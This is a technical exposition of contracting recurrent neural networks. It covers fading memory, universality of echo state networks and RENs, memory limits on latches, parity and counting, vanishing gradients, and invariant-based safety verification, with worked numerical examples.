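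For the one-neuron network with α = 0.8 and L = 1, setting λ = 0.9 gives a factor of 9. If two inputs between −1 and 1 agree over the last 50 steps, their weighted distance is at most 0.0103, so the states differ by at most 0.093. Summing the series directly gives a much smaller bound, 0.00014.

Grigoryeva and Ortega show that L is unnecessary if the inputs and states stay in bounded sets and the update is continuous. For example, the update x/2 + u² has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs, but it has fading memory when the inputs are bounded.

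A contracting network with Lipschitz update and output maps can approximate the filter with impulse response h(k) = 1/(k+1)², but cannot compute it exactly. Changing one input k steps ago by one unit changes the network's present output by at most a constant times αᵏ, where α < 1 is the contraction rate. The same change alters the filter's output by 1/(k+1)², which is larger than the network's bound when k is large.

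### Why the proofs need compactness

Approximation theorems usually require a compact set, in which every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The set of bounded input histories is infinite-dimensional, and it is not compact under the ordinary distance. For example, one history can have a single pulse of height 1 one step ago, another can have it two steps ago, and so on. Any two of these histories are at distance 1 from each other, so no subsequence converges.

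Under the weighted distance, histories with a single pulse converge to the zero history as the pulse moves further into the past, because its weight shrinks. More generally, any sequence of bounded histories has a convergent subsequence. We can choose a subsequence along which the latest input converges, then a further subsequence along which the input before it converges, and so on. After enough steps, the remaining inputs are so far in the past that they have almost no weight.

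A continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous, so a single δ works for every history. If no input exceeds M, choose k so that M·w(k) < δ. Replacing all inputs at least k steps old with zeros then changes the output by less than ε, for every input and at every time. The filter is thus within ε of a continuous function of the last k inputs, which a polynomial or a feedforward network can approximate. Boyd and Chua prove the polynomial version. Without compactness, there might be no single k that works for every history.

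In *Fading memory and the convolution theorem*, Ortega and Rossmannek (2024) call this compactness the main mathematical feature that fading memory provides. They also compare several definitions of fading memory, some of which coincide when each input lies in a compact set but differ otherwise.

### Universality of echo state networks

An echo state network computes

x(t) = σ(A x(t−1) + C u(t) + ζ),  y(t) = W x(t),

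where σ is an activation function and ζ a vector of biases. Grigoryeva and Ortega prove that for every fading-memory filter with bounded inputs and every ε > 0, some network of this form stays within ε of the filter for all time.

Their proof first approximates the filter by a contracting system that is linear in its state, with coefficients that are polynomials in the input, and then approximates that system's update by a neural network. If the two updates differ by at most (1 − r)ε and the first system contracts at rate r, the states never differ by more than ε, since each step multiplies the old error by at most r and adds at most (1 − r)ε. At r = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the neural network has to match each update to within 0.0001.

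The approximating network need not contract. For example, 0.9x + 0.001 sin(500x) is always within 0.001 of 0.9x, but its slope reaches 1.4. The 2018 theorem therefore doesn't ensure that the network has the echo state property.

Gonon and Ortega (2020) closed this gap in *Fading memory echo state networks are universal* for every activation that is bounded, non-constant and Lipschitz. As in the compactness argument, they start from a function of the current input and the last K inputs. They approximate it by a network with one hidden layer, and supply the old inputs through a delay line made of groups of neurons, where each group passes a close copy of its input to the next. Connections run only from earlier groups to later ones, so an input no longer affects the state after K + 1 steps, which gives the network both the echo state property and fading memory.

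These networks also contract. If the activation's slope never exceeds 1, as with tanh, they pass the diagonal-metric test for any contraction rate, because the connections run one way and each group can be given a much smaller weight in the metric than the group before it. Requiring contraction therefore does not limit what echo state networks can approximate, provided that they can be as large as necessary.

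### What follows for RENs

RENs include every network that passes the diagonal-metric test, so they too can approximate every fading-memory filter with bounded inputs. These filters include every contracting system whose update and output are Lipschitz, since all such systems have fading memory.

This argument limits the output error but not the Lipschitz bound of the approximating REN. As the sine example showed, a function can be very close to another and still be much steeper. The argument therefore doesn't prove that RENs with a prescribed bound γ can approximate every contracting system with the same bound.

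Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, describe RENs as parameterizing "rich classes" of contracting and Lipschitz systems. They also prove a different kind of completeness result, about feedback controllers built around a freely chosen stable component. For certain classes of nonlinear plants, these controllers can produce every contracting and Lipschitz closed loop if the component can be any contracting and Lipschitz system. Using a REN as the component adds an approximation step that depends on both the network's size and its Lipschitz bound.

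### Size and training

None of these universality theorems gives a sufficient number of neurons. Boyd and Chua called the question of size harder and knew of no general procedure for finding the approximation from input-output measurements. Grigoryeva and Ortega write that their theorem does not fully explain why echo state networks work in practice with random A, C and ζ.

Fading memory alone cannot bound the size of the network needed to approximate a system. The delay y(t) = u(t−k) has fading memory for every k, but with inputs between −1 and 1, any recurrent network with a continuous update and output needs at least k state variables to reproduce it with an error below 1. The proof uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which implies that a continuous map from the surface of a k-dimensional cube centred at the origin to fewer than k numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points.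 Each point on the surface is a sequence of k inputs, at least one of which is 1 or −1, and the map gives the state that the network reaches after that sequence. If the network has fewer than k state variables, some sequence and its negative lead to the same state. Given the same inputs from then on, the network produces the same outputs for both, but the correct outputs at some later step are 1 and −1, so the error for at least one of them is 1 or more.

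This lower limit also applies to unconstrained networks. A linear delay line with k states reaches it and is contracting. It contracts at any rate α, however small, because the constant K can be made large enough to offset the delay. For a delay of 1,000 steps at α = 0.5, K has to be at least 2⁹⁹⁹. A small α therefore means short memory only if K is moderate.

### Replacing a contracting network with a window

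Miller and Hardt give an explicit window length for networks that contract at every step (K = 1). They assume that no input is larger than B, that L limits the effect of the input as before, and that the network starts at zero and stays there while the input is zero. The truncated copy restarts from zero k steps before each output and reads only the inputs since then.

The proof takes two lines. The size of the full network's state is at most LB(1 + α + α² + …) = LB/(1 − α). When the copy restarts, the gap between the two states is therefore at most LB/(1 − α), and since both then read the same inputs, k steps shrink it to at most αᵏLB/(1 − α). This is below ε if

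k ≥ log(LB/((1 − α)ε)) / log(1/α).

With L = B = 1, the bound gives these window lengths:

| contraction rate | k for ε = 0.01 | k for ε = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 66 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 1,146 |
| 0.999 | about 11,500 | about 13,800 |

Increasing the precision tenfold lengthens the window modestly, whereas raising the rate from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it more than twelve times longer. If the output is a Lipschitz function of the state, its Lipschitz constant multiplies LB inside the logarithm.

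A contracting network therefore doesn't need recurrence to represent what it computes, but recurrence greatly reduces the amount of computation. At a rate of 0.999, the recurrent network updates its state once per output, while the truncated copy may need 11,500 updates. Writing out the copy as a feedforward network without shared weights also multiplies the number of weights by k. Miller and Hardt acknowledge these drawbacks and add that a recurrent structure may be a useful bias for learning. Their conjecture that feedforward networks can approximate all recurrent networks trained in practice goes beyond the lemma, because many of those networks do not satisfy its assumption.

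They also prove that training can find the truncated version. If the full and truncated models start from the same weights and gradient descent uses step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their predictions are within ε of each other after N steps, provided that k is large enough. But the required k grows in proportion to β log N, and the bound on β is of order 1/(1 − α)³, or about a million at α = 0.99 before constant factors. In their simulations, the bound on the distance between the two sets of weights failed for constant step sizes and for steps that shrank like 1/√t.

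### The curse of memory

Linear networks are the easiest setting for studying how the necessary size depends on the target's memory. In *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Li, E and colleagues (2020) consider the continuous-time network dh/dt = Wh + Ux with output cᵀh. An input from s time units ago contributes to the output with weight cᵀe^(Ws)U, which is typically a sum of exponentials. Approximating a linear target therefore means fitting the target's weighting function, ρ(s), with such sums. Li and colleagues prove that stable networks can fit ρ to any accuracy if it is integrable.

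They also give an approximation rate for targets whose memory decays exponentially. When a constant input is switched on, the target's output gradually settles. If the first a + 1 derivatives of this output shrink faster than e^(−βt), some network with m neurons has an error of at most a constant times 1/(β mᵃ). Doubling the number of neurons divides this bound by 2ᵃ, and slower decay (a smaller β) increases it.

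Li and colleagues conclude that targets with long-term memory require exponentially many neurons and make gradient training exponentially slow, which they call the curse of memory. The conclusion about neurons does not hold in general. An upper bound on the error cannot prove that a small network fails, and a small network does well on some slowly decaying targets.

For example, ρ(t) = 1/(1 + t)² decays more slowly than any exponential, but it equals the integral of s·e^(−s)·e^(−st) over all s > 0, which is a weighted combination of exponentials with every positive decay rate. Approximating the integral by the sum of s²e^(−s)e^(−st) over the eight rates s = e⁻⁵, e⁻⁴, …, e² keeps the output error below 0.01 for all inputs between −1 and 1. A window would have to cover 99 time units for the same worst-case error.

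The contrast is greater for ρ(t) = 0.1/(1 + t)^1.1, where the window has to cover about 10²⁰ time units but 51 exponentials suffice. The slowest exponential takes about 5 × 10²⁰ time units to halve, so the network contracts extremely slowly, and training would have to find such a rate. A network can therefore represent a smooth, slowly fading memory with few neurons, whereas an exact delay needs one state for every step.

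State-space layers use the same exponentials, but with nonlinear functions between layers. In 2023, Shida Wang and Beichen Xue proved that stacks of such layers can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence map, even though the recurrence within each layer is linear. They also found that stacking doesn't remove the exponential decay of memory. If r layers have fixed recurrences with rates of at most α and Lipschitz functions between them, an input k steps ago can affect the output by at most a constant times (k + 1)^(r−1) αᵏ. Extra layers can delay the decay by increasing the polynomial factor, but αᵏ eventually shrinks faster than that factor grows.

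### Contractive and unitary networks

Another way to preserve long memory is to use a recurrent matrix that leaves the length of every vector unchanged. Such unitary networks (orthogonal, if the weights are real) are designed to stop gradients from exploding or vanishing. In 2019, Melikasadat Emami and colleagues proved that, for bounded inputs, a unitary ReLU network with 2n neurons can exactly reproduce the input-output map of any ReLU network with n neurons that is contracting because its recurrent matrix has spectral norm below 1.

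The construction places W in the top left corner of the orthogonal matrix

[W, (I − WWᵀ)^(1/2); (I − WᵀW)^(1/2), −Wᵀ]

and gives the n extra neurons such negative biases that ReLU always sets them to zero. For example, the network x(t+1) = max(0, 0.8x(t) + u(t)), with inputs between −1 and 1, never exceeds 5 if it starts at zero. The larger matrix is [0.8, 0.6; 0.6, −0.8]. The extra neuron receives at most 0.6 × 5 = 3 from the original one, so a bias of −3 keeps it silent.

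The result does not hold in reverse. A ReLU neuron with a recurrent weight of 1 can sum non-negative inputs indefinitely, which no contracting network can do. The activation matters too. Emami and colleagues showed that for certain smooth activations, there are recurrent networks that no unitary network of any size can match.

The unitary copy in the example is not contracting, although its output from the zero state matches that of a contracting network. With zero input, copies started at (1000, 0) and (2000, 0) reach (998.2, 0) and (1998.2, 0) after two steps. The gap is still 1,000, and it returns to 1,000 every second step for about 1,100 steps. Starting both copies further out, with the same gap, makes this last as long as desired, so no K and α can satisfy the definition for all starting states. Contraction therefore depends on how a network's states represent the past, including states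 it never reaches in normal use.

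## Proofs of what contracting networks cannot do

Some simple tasks need a memory that never fades, so contracting networks can do them only for a limited time. For example, an alarm has to keep ringing after the smoke has cleared, and a turnstile has to count everyone who has passed through it.

### Why old differences disappear

Give two copies of a network different inputs up to some time s and identical inputs from then on. If their states are a distance D apart at time s, then by the definition of contraction they are at most

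K αᵏ D

apart k steps later, and this tends to zero.

Suppose the right answer is "yes" for one history and "no" for the other, and the output must be above 2/3 for yes and below 1/3 for no. Assume also that the states stay in a bounded set, as a REN's do when its inputs are bounded. A continuous readout is uniformly continuous on such a set, so there is a distance m > 0, the readout's margin, such that two states closer than m never give opposite answers. Once K αᵏ D falls below m, the network's output is wrong for at least one of the two histories at every later step.

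The conclusion would be false without a margin. The network x(t+1) = x(t)/3 + 2u(t)/3, with inputs 0 and 1, contracts at rate 1/3, yet the base-3 digits of its state record every past input, newest first. A readout with infinite precision could therefore recover the first input. After 40 steps, however, that input changes the state by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which double-precision arithmetic cannot resolve.

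The argument applies directly to three standard tasks:

- A one-bit latch receives a pulse of 1 or −1, followed by zeros, and has to output the sign of the pulse for ever. The two cases receive the same input after the pulse, so their states converge.
- A parity network reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Changing one early input reverses the right answer at every later time, whatever comes next.
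- A counter reports how many 1s have arrived. One extra early 1 changes every later count by one. An unbounded counter also fails for a simpler reason, because a continuous readout of a bounded state cannot produce arbitrarily large numbers.

Other recurrent networks don't have this limitation. The University of Notre Dame's *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) gives a theorem, credited to Marvin Minsky, that simple recurrent ReLU networks with integer weights can recognize any regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize, such as the strings with an odd number of 1s.

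Hammer and Tiño (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, prove that contracting networks can simulate every definite memory machine, a machine whose output depends only on a fixed number of the latest inputs. By the window argument, they can do nothing more, up to a small error. The restriction also helps learning, because with a fixed contraction rate, the number of examples needed to learn to a given accuracy has a bound that holds for every data distribution. Recurrent networks in general have no such bound.

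### A memory budget

Solving K αᵏ D ≥ m for k gives the longest time for which a difference can stay readable:

k ≤ log(K D / m) / log(1/α).

This is the calculation behind Miller and Hardt's window length, with the readout's margin in place of the approximation error.

| contraction rate α | K D/m = 100 | K D/m = 10,000 | K D/m = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 steps | 13 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 87 | 131 |
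| 0.99 | 458 | 916 | 1,374 |
| 0.999 | 4,602 | 9,205 | 13,808 |

As with the window length, moving α closer to 1 lengthens the horizon far more than shrinking the margin does.

Simple networks reach these limits. The update x(t+1) = αx(t) + u(t) works as a temporary latch, because k steps after a pulse of ±1 the state is ±αᵏ. With α = 0.99 and a margin of 0.02 between the two states, it holds the bit for 458 steps, the most the limit allows. For parity, encode a 0 as u = 1 and a 1 as u = −1, start at x = 1 and use x(t+1) = αu(t)x(t). The sign of x gives the parity, and its magnitude after k steps is again αᵏ.

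Counting is harder. The network x(t+1) = αx(t) + u(t) can count the 1s in a binary input u if we round its state to the nearest whole number, but the count is reliable for only 10 steps at α = 0.99 and 100 steps at α = 0.9999.

The price of a long horizon is sensitivity to noise. Suppose that every input after the pulse may be off by up to ε. The linear latch still has the right sign after T steps only if

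ε < 1/(α⁻¹ + α⁻² + … + α⁻ᵀ).

For T = 458, the limit is 0.0001 at α = 0.99 and 0.0017 at α = 0.999. It never exceeds 1/458, or about 0.0022, however close α is to 1.

A larger network can tolerate more noise. In a delay line whose neurons each restore the signal to full strength before passing it on, the tolerable noise does not shrink as T grows. Like the delay lines described earlier, this network contracts but needs more neurons and a much larger K for larger T.

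No design can do these tasks with a small Lipschitz bound γ. Changing a latch's pulse from −1 to 1 changes the input by 2 at one step and the correct output by 2 at each of T steps, so γ must be at least ‖Δy‖/‖Δu‖ = √T. A network with γ = 10 therefore cannot hold such a bit for more than 100 steps, whatever its contraction rate. Parity with outputs of ±1 gives the same limit. For a counter, comparing an input of all zeros with one of all ones shows that γ must be at least about 0.58T.

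### Storing a bit robustly makes gradients vanish

The best-known result about latches concerns training. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, wanted a system that stores information for any length of time, resists noise and is trainable in reasonable time. They proved that if the system stores information in attractors, robust storage makes gradient descent inefficient. (An attractor is a set of states that draws in nearby trajectories.)

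Their test case was the one-neuron network x(t+1) = tanh(w x(t) + u(t)) with w above 1. With no input, it has two attracting states, x̄ and −x̄, and the sign of x is the stored bit. Inputs smaller than a threshold h* can never flip the sign, even if they last for ever. Larger inputs flip it if they last long enough. Working out where one of the two attracting states disappears gives

h* = √(w(w − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/w).

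Training a network by gradient descent to learn what to store requires computing how a small change in an early state affects the final one. That effect is the product of the update's slopes at each step between them. Near an attractor, every slope is below 1.

| weight w | noise threshold h* | slope at the attractor | effect of a small change after 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 | 0.007 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
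| 1.25 | 0.078 | 0.62 | 0.00007 |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A higher weight protects the bit better but makes the gradient vanish faster. The general theorems show why. If the Jacobian has norm at most λ < 1 within a distance d of the undisturbed trajectory, noise of up to (1 − λ)d per step cannot push the state further than d from that trajectory, and the effect of a small early change shrinks at least as fast as λᵗ. A smaller λ therefore improves noise resistance but weakens the gradient.

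The paper defines the safe region by the Jacobian's eigenvalues, but the proof needs its norm, because small eigenvalues alone do not guarantee contraction.

The gradient with respect to the weights sums contributions from every earlier step, and the recent steps dominate. A moderate change in the weights might send the state to the other attractor and correct the error, but the gradient reflects only the effect of infinitesimal changes, which leave the state at its current attractor.

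Bengio and colleagues also trained the neuron on sequences in which the first three inputs were adjustable and the rest were noise. On sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was large or the initial weight small. With an initial weight of w = 1.25 and a noise variance of 0.2, training became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer. Vanishing gradients may not be the only cause, because the threshold at that weight is just 0.078, so the noise could often have erased the bit.

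Of six training methods tested on parity, only simulated annealing, a slow random search, and a method that sends discrete error signals through hard-threshold neurons could solve it. But the theorem does not make training impossible. Training that started with short sequences quickly found suitable weights for both the latch and parity.

### A latch contracts, but not everywhere

A latch contracts near each of its two attractors, where its Jacobian is small, but not between them, so it is not a contracting network. With w = 2 and no input, the slope of the update is below 1 only where |x| is above 0.44. Two copies started at 0.5 and 1 both converge to 0.96, but two copies started at 0.5 and −0.5 move apart and settle 1.92 apart.

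*A state-space characterization of reliability in FitzHugh-Nagumo neurons and networks* (2025) defines a contraction region as a convex set of states in which the distance between two trajectories shrinks exponentially for as long as both remain inside it. The latch has two such regions, one on each side of zero.

Gradients vanish in both contracting networks and latches, but only contracting networks lose information about the past. The derivative of a contracting network's final state with respect to its initial state is small everywhere, so even a large initial difference has little effect on the final state. In a latch, the derivative is tiny near both attractors but reaches 2ᵀ after T steps in a narrow band around zero, so a large initial difference that spans this band survives.

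*Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2019) also distinguishes vanishing gradients from the absence of attractors. It compares an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM constrained to meet Miller and Hardt's stability conditions, and a network with an orthogonal recurrent matrix.

One task was to generate a sine wave whose frequency depends on a constant input. Under a constant input, every contracting network settles to a single fixed point, so it cannot keep oscillating. The stable LSTM ended with a mean squared error of 0.49, about what a constant output of zero would give. The other two had errors below 0.005.

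The other task was to report the order of two symbols that appeared within the first 49 steps. At length 100, all three networks were perfect. At length 200, the stable LSTM fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The ordinary LSTM dropped to chance at length 300, while the orthogonal network still scored 97% at length 500. The stable LSTM's failure agrees with the memory budget but does not prove that the budget was the cause, since the ordinary LSTM also failed even though it can represent a latch.

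A contracting network can become part of a latch if its output is fed back as input. For example, tanh(0.5x + u) contracts at rate 0.5, but setting u = 1.5x turns it into the latch tanh(2x). Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback helps explain why stable models work well on many tasks in which each prediction becomes the next input.

### Weaker requirements and what they cost

A linear network whose recurrent matrix is orthogonal, and so has norm exactly 1, keeps the distance between any two states constant when both receive the same inputs. A one-dimensional example is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), which is both a latch and a counter. Input errors also persist and add up, so a constant sensor error of 0.01 shifts the state by 1 after 100 steps.

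But activations can shrink the state even when the matrix does not, as Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Input-Output Equivalence of Unitary and Contractive RNNs*. With tanh and w = 1, a bit stored as ±1 fades to about ±0.12 after 100 steps and ±0.012 after 10,000. This is much slower than exponential decay, but the bit is still lost. With the logistic sigmoid, whose slope is at most 1/4, an orthogonal network even contracts at rate 1/4.

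An orthogonal matrix also limits how training can create new attractors. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it prevents one stable state from splitting into two, which is how the tanh neuron becomes a latch as w passes 1. In their symbol task, the orthogonal network instead moved a cloud of existing fixed points.

A network with a separate contraction region around each attractor can store bits and correct small errors. But unlike in a globally contracting network, a bad starting state or one large disturbance can change its behaviour permanently. A certificate must therefore also show that trajectories stay inside their region.

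Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, prove that no recurrent network with Gaussian noise in its neurons can reliably recognize the strings that begin with 0, whatever its size and weights. Such a network can recognize a language only if, for all strings longer than some fixed length, a fixed number of symbols at the end determines whether the string belongs to the language.

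The proof is itself a contraction argument. Each noisy step multiplies the distance between two probability distributions over the state by at most 1 − c, for some c > 0. When noise is rarely large enough to flip a bit, c can be tiny. At c = 10⁻⁶, the argument rules out 90% reliability only after about 223,000 steps. Maass and Orponen showed in 1997 that networks can still recognize every regular language if the noise is bounded and small enough.

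**Contraction for some inputs only.** In a gated network such as a GRU, the input can control when the state is forgotten. While the gate holds the state at its old value, the difference between the states of two copies of the network does not shrink, so the contraction guarantee depends on the inputs.

*The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) excludes models with input-dependent decay from a theorem about how recurrent models forget. The theorem assumes contraction at every point of a region that trajectories never leave, but these models may contract only on average. Input-dependent decay also matters for state tracking in the linear recurrences used for language.

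**Contraction of areas.** A system is k-contracting if it shrinks every small k-dimensional volume exponentially as it carries the volume along. When k = 1, this is ordinary contraction of lengths. When k = 2, areas must shrink, but lengths may grow in one direction if they shrink enough in the others.

For the network dx/dt = −ax + W f(x), with activation slopes between −1 and 1, *A sufficient condition for k-contraction in Lurie systems* (2022) proves k-contraction if

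σ₁² + … + σ_k² < k a²,

where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of W, largest first. If the condition holds for k = 2 and f is bounded, every trajectory converges to an equilibrium, but there may be several. Take a = 1, f = tanh and W = diag(1.2, 0.5). Ordinary contraction fails because the first neuron has stable states at about 0.79 and −0.79. But 1.2² + 0.5² = 1.69 is below 2, so areas shrink and the network can hold a bit.

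Associative memories store each pattern as an equilibrium. *Contraction and k-contraction in Lurie systems with applications to networked systems* (2022) cites conditions under which a Hopfield network with n neurons has 3ⁿ equilibria. Such a network cannot contract in any norm, because a contracting network has at most one equilibrium.

Convergence to an equilibrium rules out sustained oscillation and chaos, but the equilibrium the network reaches can still depend on its starting state. The result also applies only to networks without a changing input. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) expects k-contraction to become important in designing neural networks, but this is a hope for future work.

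Revay and colleagues mention that the REN's matrix inequality also works with a rate α > 1, which allows "slowly expanding" networks. The certificate then limits how fast gaps between trajectories can grow. Since even slow exponential growth eventually becomes large, the bound is useful only over short runs.

A rate α slightly above 1 allows a latch, but not a robust one. For example, α = 1.01 allows a single tanh neuron to have a weight of up to 1.01. At that weight, the neuron stores the bit as about ±0.17, and a sustained input of only 0.0007 can erase it.

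## What follows from a contraction guarantee and what does not

A contracting network has a rate α and a metric P such that, when two copies of the network receive the same input, each step multiplies the distance between their states by at most α. We write |z|_P for the length of z in this metric. If α and P are known, a few lines of algebra give bounds on the state that hold at every time step.

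### Bounds for unlimited time

One of these bounds follows directly from the definition, because the effect of the starting state dies out. In the one-neuron network with α = 0.8, the choice of starting state between −1 and 1 changes the state after 35 steps by less than 0.001. This is useful because the starting state is rarely known, as Manchester and colleagues point out.

**A set that the state never leaves.** Let c be the largest value of |f(0, u)|_P over all allowed inputs u. Since f(x, u) differs from f(0, u) by at most α|x|_P,

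|f(x, u)|_P ≤ α|x|_P + c.

Let R = c/(1 − α). If |x|_P is at most R, the right-hand side is at most αR + c = R, so a state in the ball of radius R around the origin stays there. For a state outside the ball, the excess of |x|_P over R is multiplied by at most α at each step.

In the one-neuron network with inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, c is tanh(0.1) = 0.0997 and the ball's radius R is 0.498. The range of tanh alone would give only the looser bound of 1. The largest state the network can reach from zero is about 0.39. The ball can be centred on any other state, and a centre in the middle of the network's working range usually makes it smaller. The argument requires c to be finite, which it always is for a REN with bounded inputs.

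**A tube around a nominal run.** Now let one copy run undisturbed while a disturbance d(t), with |d(t)|_P ≤ δ, moves the state of the other at every step. As when the inputs differ, each step shrinks the old gap by α and adds at most δ, so copies that start together never get further apart than

δ/(1 − α).

This radius does not depend on the input or on how long the network runs.

The metric diag(1, 16) proved that the linear update with recurrent matrix [0.5, 2; 0, 0] contracts at α ≈ 0.707. Because the metric is diagonal, it proves the same rate for two tanh neurons with that matrix. If noise of ordinary length at most 0.01 disturbs the neurons' state at every step, its length in the metric is at most 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so the tube's radius in the metric is 0.04/(1 − 0.707) ≈ 0.137. In ordinary coordinates, the tube's cross-section is an ellipse that extends 0.137 along the first neuron and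 0.034 along the second.

The worst possible noise moves the state by only 0.051. The bound is larger partly because it covers the case where all the noise enters the second neuron, where the metric weights it four times as heavily. If the noise is known to enter only the first neuron, the bound's radius falls to 0.034, compared with a true worst case of 0.02.

When the metric varies with the state, the proof needs more than a recursion for the gap between the two runs. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) connects them by a continuous family of intermediate runs, each with a fraction of the disturbance.

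The centre of the tube can also move with the input. Bullo and colleagues centre it, in continuous time, on the resting state that the current input would produce if held constant. The same argument works in discrete time. If L limits how strongly the input enters f and the input changes by at most v per step, the state eventually lags the resting point by at most Lv/(1 − α)². With α = 0.8, L = 1 and v = 0.001, the lag is at most 0.025. The factor 1 − α is squared because a slow network takes longer to approach its resting point, and that point also moves further for a given change of input.

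A layer can have a tube even if no single rate below 1 holds for all its inputs. Humphries and Midgley prove this for the form of Mamba's update that is a weighted average of the old state and a target. Suppose that two runs start from the same state, their timescales differ by at most a factor e^ρ at every step and their targets differ by at most η. If the starting state and one run's targets never exceed M in size, the two states stay within

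η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

of each other for ever. With M = 1, equal targets and timescales that differ by up to 1%, the radius is 0.02. A short timescale weakens the contraction, but it weakens the disturbance by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays bounded.

If the input to a contracting network repeats every T steps, the state converges to a cycle that also repeats every T steps. One full period of the input maps each state to a later one, and this map multiplies distances by at most αᵀ. By Banach's theorem, it has exactly one fixed point. A trajectory that starts there returns to it after T steps and repeats the same cycle, and every other trajectory converges to that cycle. For example, if the input to x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t) alternates between 1 and −1, the state settles into alternating between 2/3 and −2/3.

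If a system does not contract, its state may have a longer period than its input. For example, with a constant input of zero and a starting value of 1, x(t+1) = −x(t) + u(t) alternates between 1 and −1. *A linear dissipativity approach to incremental input-to-state stability* (2024), which treats a class of linear systems in feedback with a static nonlinearity, also covers almost periodic inputs, such as the sum of two tones whose periods have no common multiple.

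### Replacing the search for an invariant

An ordinary trained network has no known set that its state cannot leave, so a verifier has to find one. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) automates this search. The existing general method was unrolling, which copies the network once for each time step and verifies the copies as a single feedforward network. In the worst case, verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

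Jacoby and colleagues look instead for an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and preserved by every step. If no state that satisfies the condition gives an unsafe output, the network is safe. Their running example is the neuron x(t+1) = max(0, x(t) + u(t)), which starts at zero and receives inputs between −3 and 3. The condition x(t) ≤ 3t is an invariant because each input adds at most 3. After five steps the state is at most 15, so the output stays below 16 for that long. The time limit is necessary, since six inputs of 3 take the state to 18.

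For a single neuron, the method tries conditions of the form x(t) ≤ s·t and finds a suitable slope s by binary search. If s is too small, a step can violate the condition, and if s is too large, the condition doesn't rule out the unsafe outputs. When a layer has several recurrent neurons, raising one slope can invalidate the bound on another neuron, so Jacoby and colleagues use mixed-integer programming to find compatible slopes. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant in every case where one exists, so a search may fail even when the network is safe.

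They tested the method on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each, with two, four or eight recurrent neurons per recurrent layer. In 2,850 queries, they checked whether changing every input value by up to 0.01 could make the runner-up speaker outscore the top one after a given number of steps, between 2 and 20. The tool proved robustness for 1,919 queries (67%) and left the rest undecided. The median time was 5.4 seconds, but one query took 5,701 seconds. On a smaller network, the tool settled a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while an unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

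The success rate fell for longer runs because the linear bounds keep growing, although the neurons' values mostly do not. A contracting network avoids this problem. If the recurrent weight in the running example is changed from 1 to 0.5, the trapping ball has radius 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6, so the output stays below 16 forever, with no need to search for a bound. A linear condition still needs a slope of at least 3, because the first input can raise the state from 0 to 3. After t steps it then limits the output only to 1.5t + 1.5, which passes 16 at the tenth step.

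The contraction proof determines the invariant ball without taking into account the property to be verified, so the ball may be too large to be useful. A search for an invariant can tailor it to the property, and can also succeed on networks that do not contract, for which this ball doesn't exist.

Contraction gives an invariant ball of states, but we must still check that states in the ball cannot produce unsafe outputs. For a linear output y = qᵀx, the largest value on the ball is R√(qᵀP⁻¹q). For a neural readout, the check is a feedforward verification problem over the states in the ball and the allowed inputs. This problem can be hard for a large readout, but its size does not grow with the length of the run.

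Suppose the one-neuron network with inputs up to 0.1 must keep its state below 0.5. The ball has radius 0.498, which proves that the network meets this limit. If the limit is 0.45, the ball contains unsafe states and the check fails, even though the state never exceeds 0.39 when it starts at zero. Passing the whole interval through the update twice shrinks it to [-0.437, 0.437]. The state cannot leave this smaller interval either, which proves that the network is safe.

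For a tube to guarantee safety, the nominal run has to stay further from the unsafe region than the tube is wide. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds safety margins this way, from predictions of the undisturbed system and a contraction tube around them. A simulation covers only a finite stretch of the nominal run, but that is enough for a periodic input, because once the initial transient has died out, checking one period covers all later ones.

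### What the guarantee leaves open

A contracting network can be useless. For example, a network that sets its state and output to zero at every step contracts with α = 0 and has a Lipschitz bound of zero, but as a brake controller it would never brake. Manchester and colleagues justify stability constraints more modestly, as a way to keep a model well behaved when the data are incomplete.

Contraction also permits large transients. The update x ↦ Ax with A = [0, 1000; 0, 0] sends every state to the origin in two steps, so it contracts at any positive rate α with K = 1000/α. But two states that differ by 0.001 in only the second coordinate differ by 1 in the first after one step. The gap shrinks at every step in a suitable metric, but a voltage or temperature limit applies in ordinary units, so a designer has to know K as well as α.

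A fast contraction rate does not imply useful robustness. The network x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 1000 u(t) halves the gap between two copies given the same input at every step, but a sensor that reads 0.01 too high eventually shifts the state by 20. A contracting REN can be just as sensitive, because its input and output weights are free. Limiting sensitivity requires prescribing the gain bound γ, and how close a trained network's actual gain is to that bound has to be measured.

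A model that is stable by construction will be stable whatever data it is fitted to, so its stability is not evidence that the real system is stable. Suppose a real process follows z(t+1) = 1.05 z(t) + u(t), and engineers fit the contracting model x(t+1) = 0.99 x(t) + u(t) to short recordings. If both start at 0.01 with no input, they differ by only 0.007 after ten steps, which sensor noise could hide. After 200 steps, the process has reached 173 and the model 0.0013.

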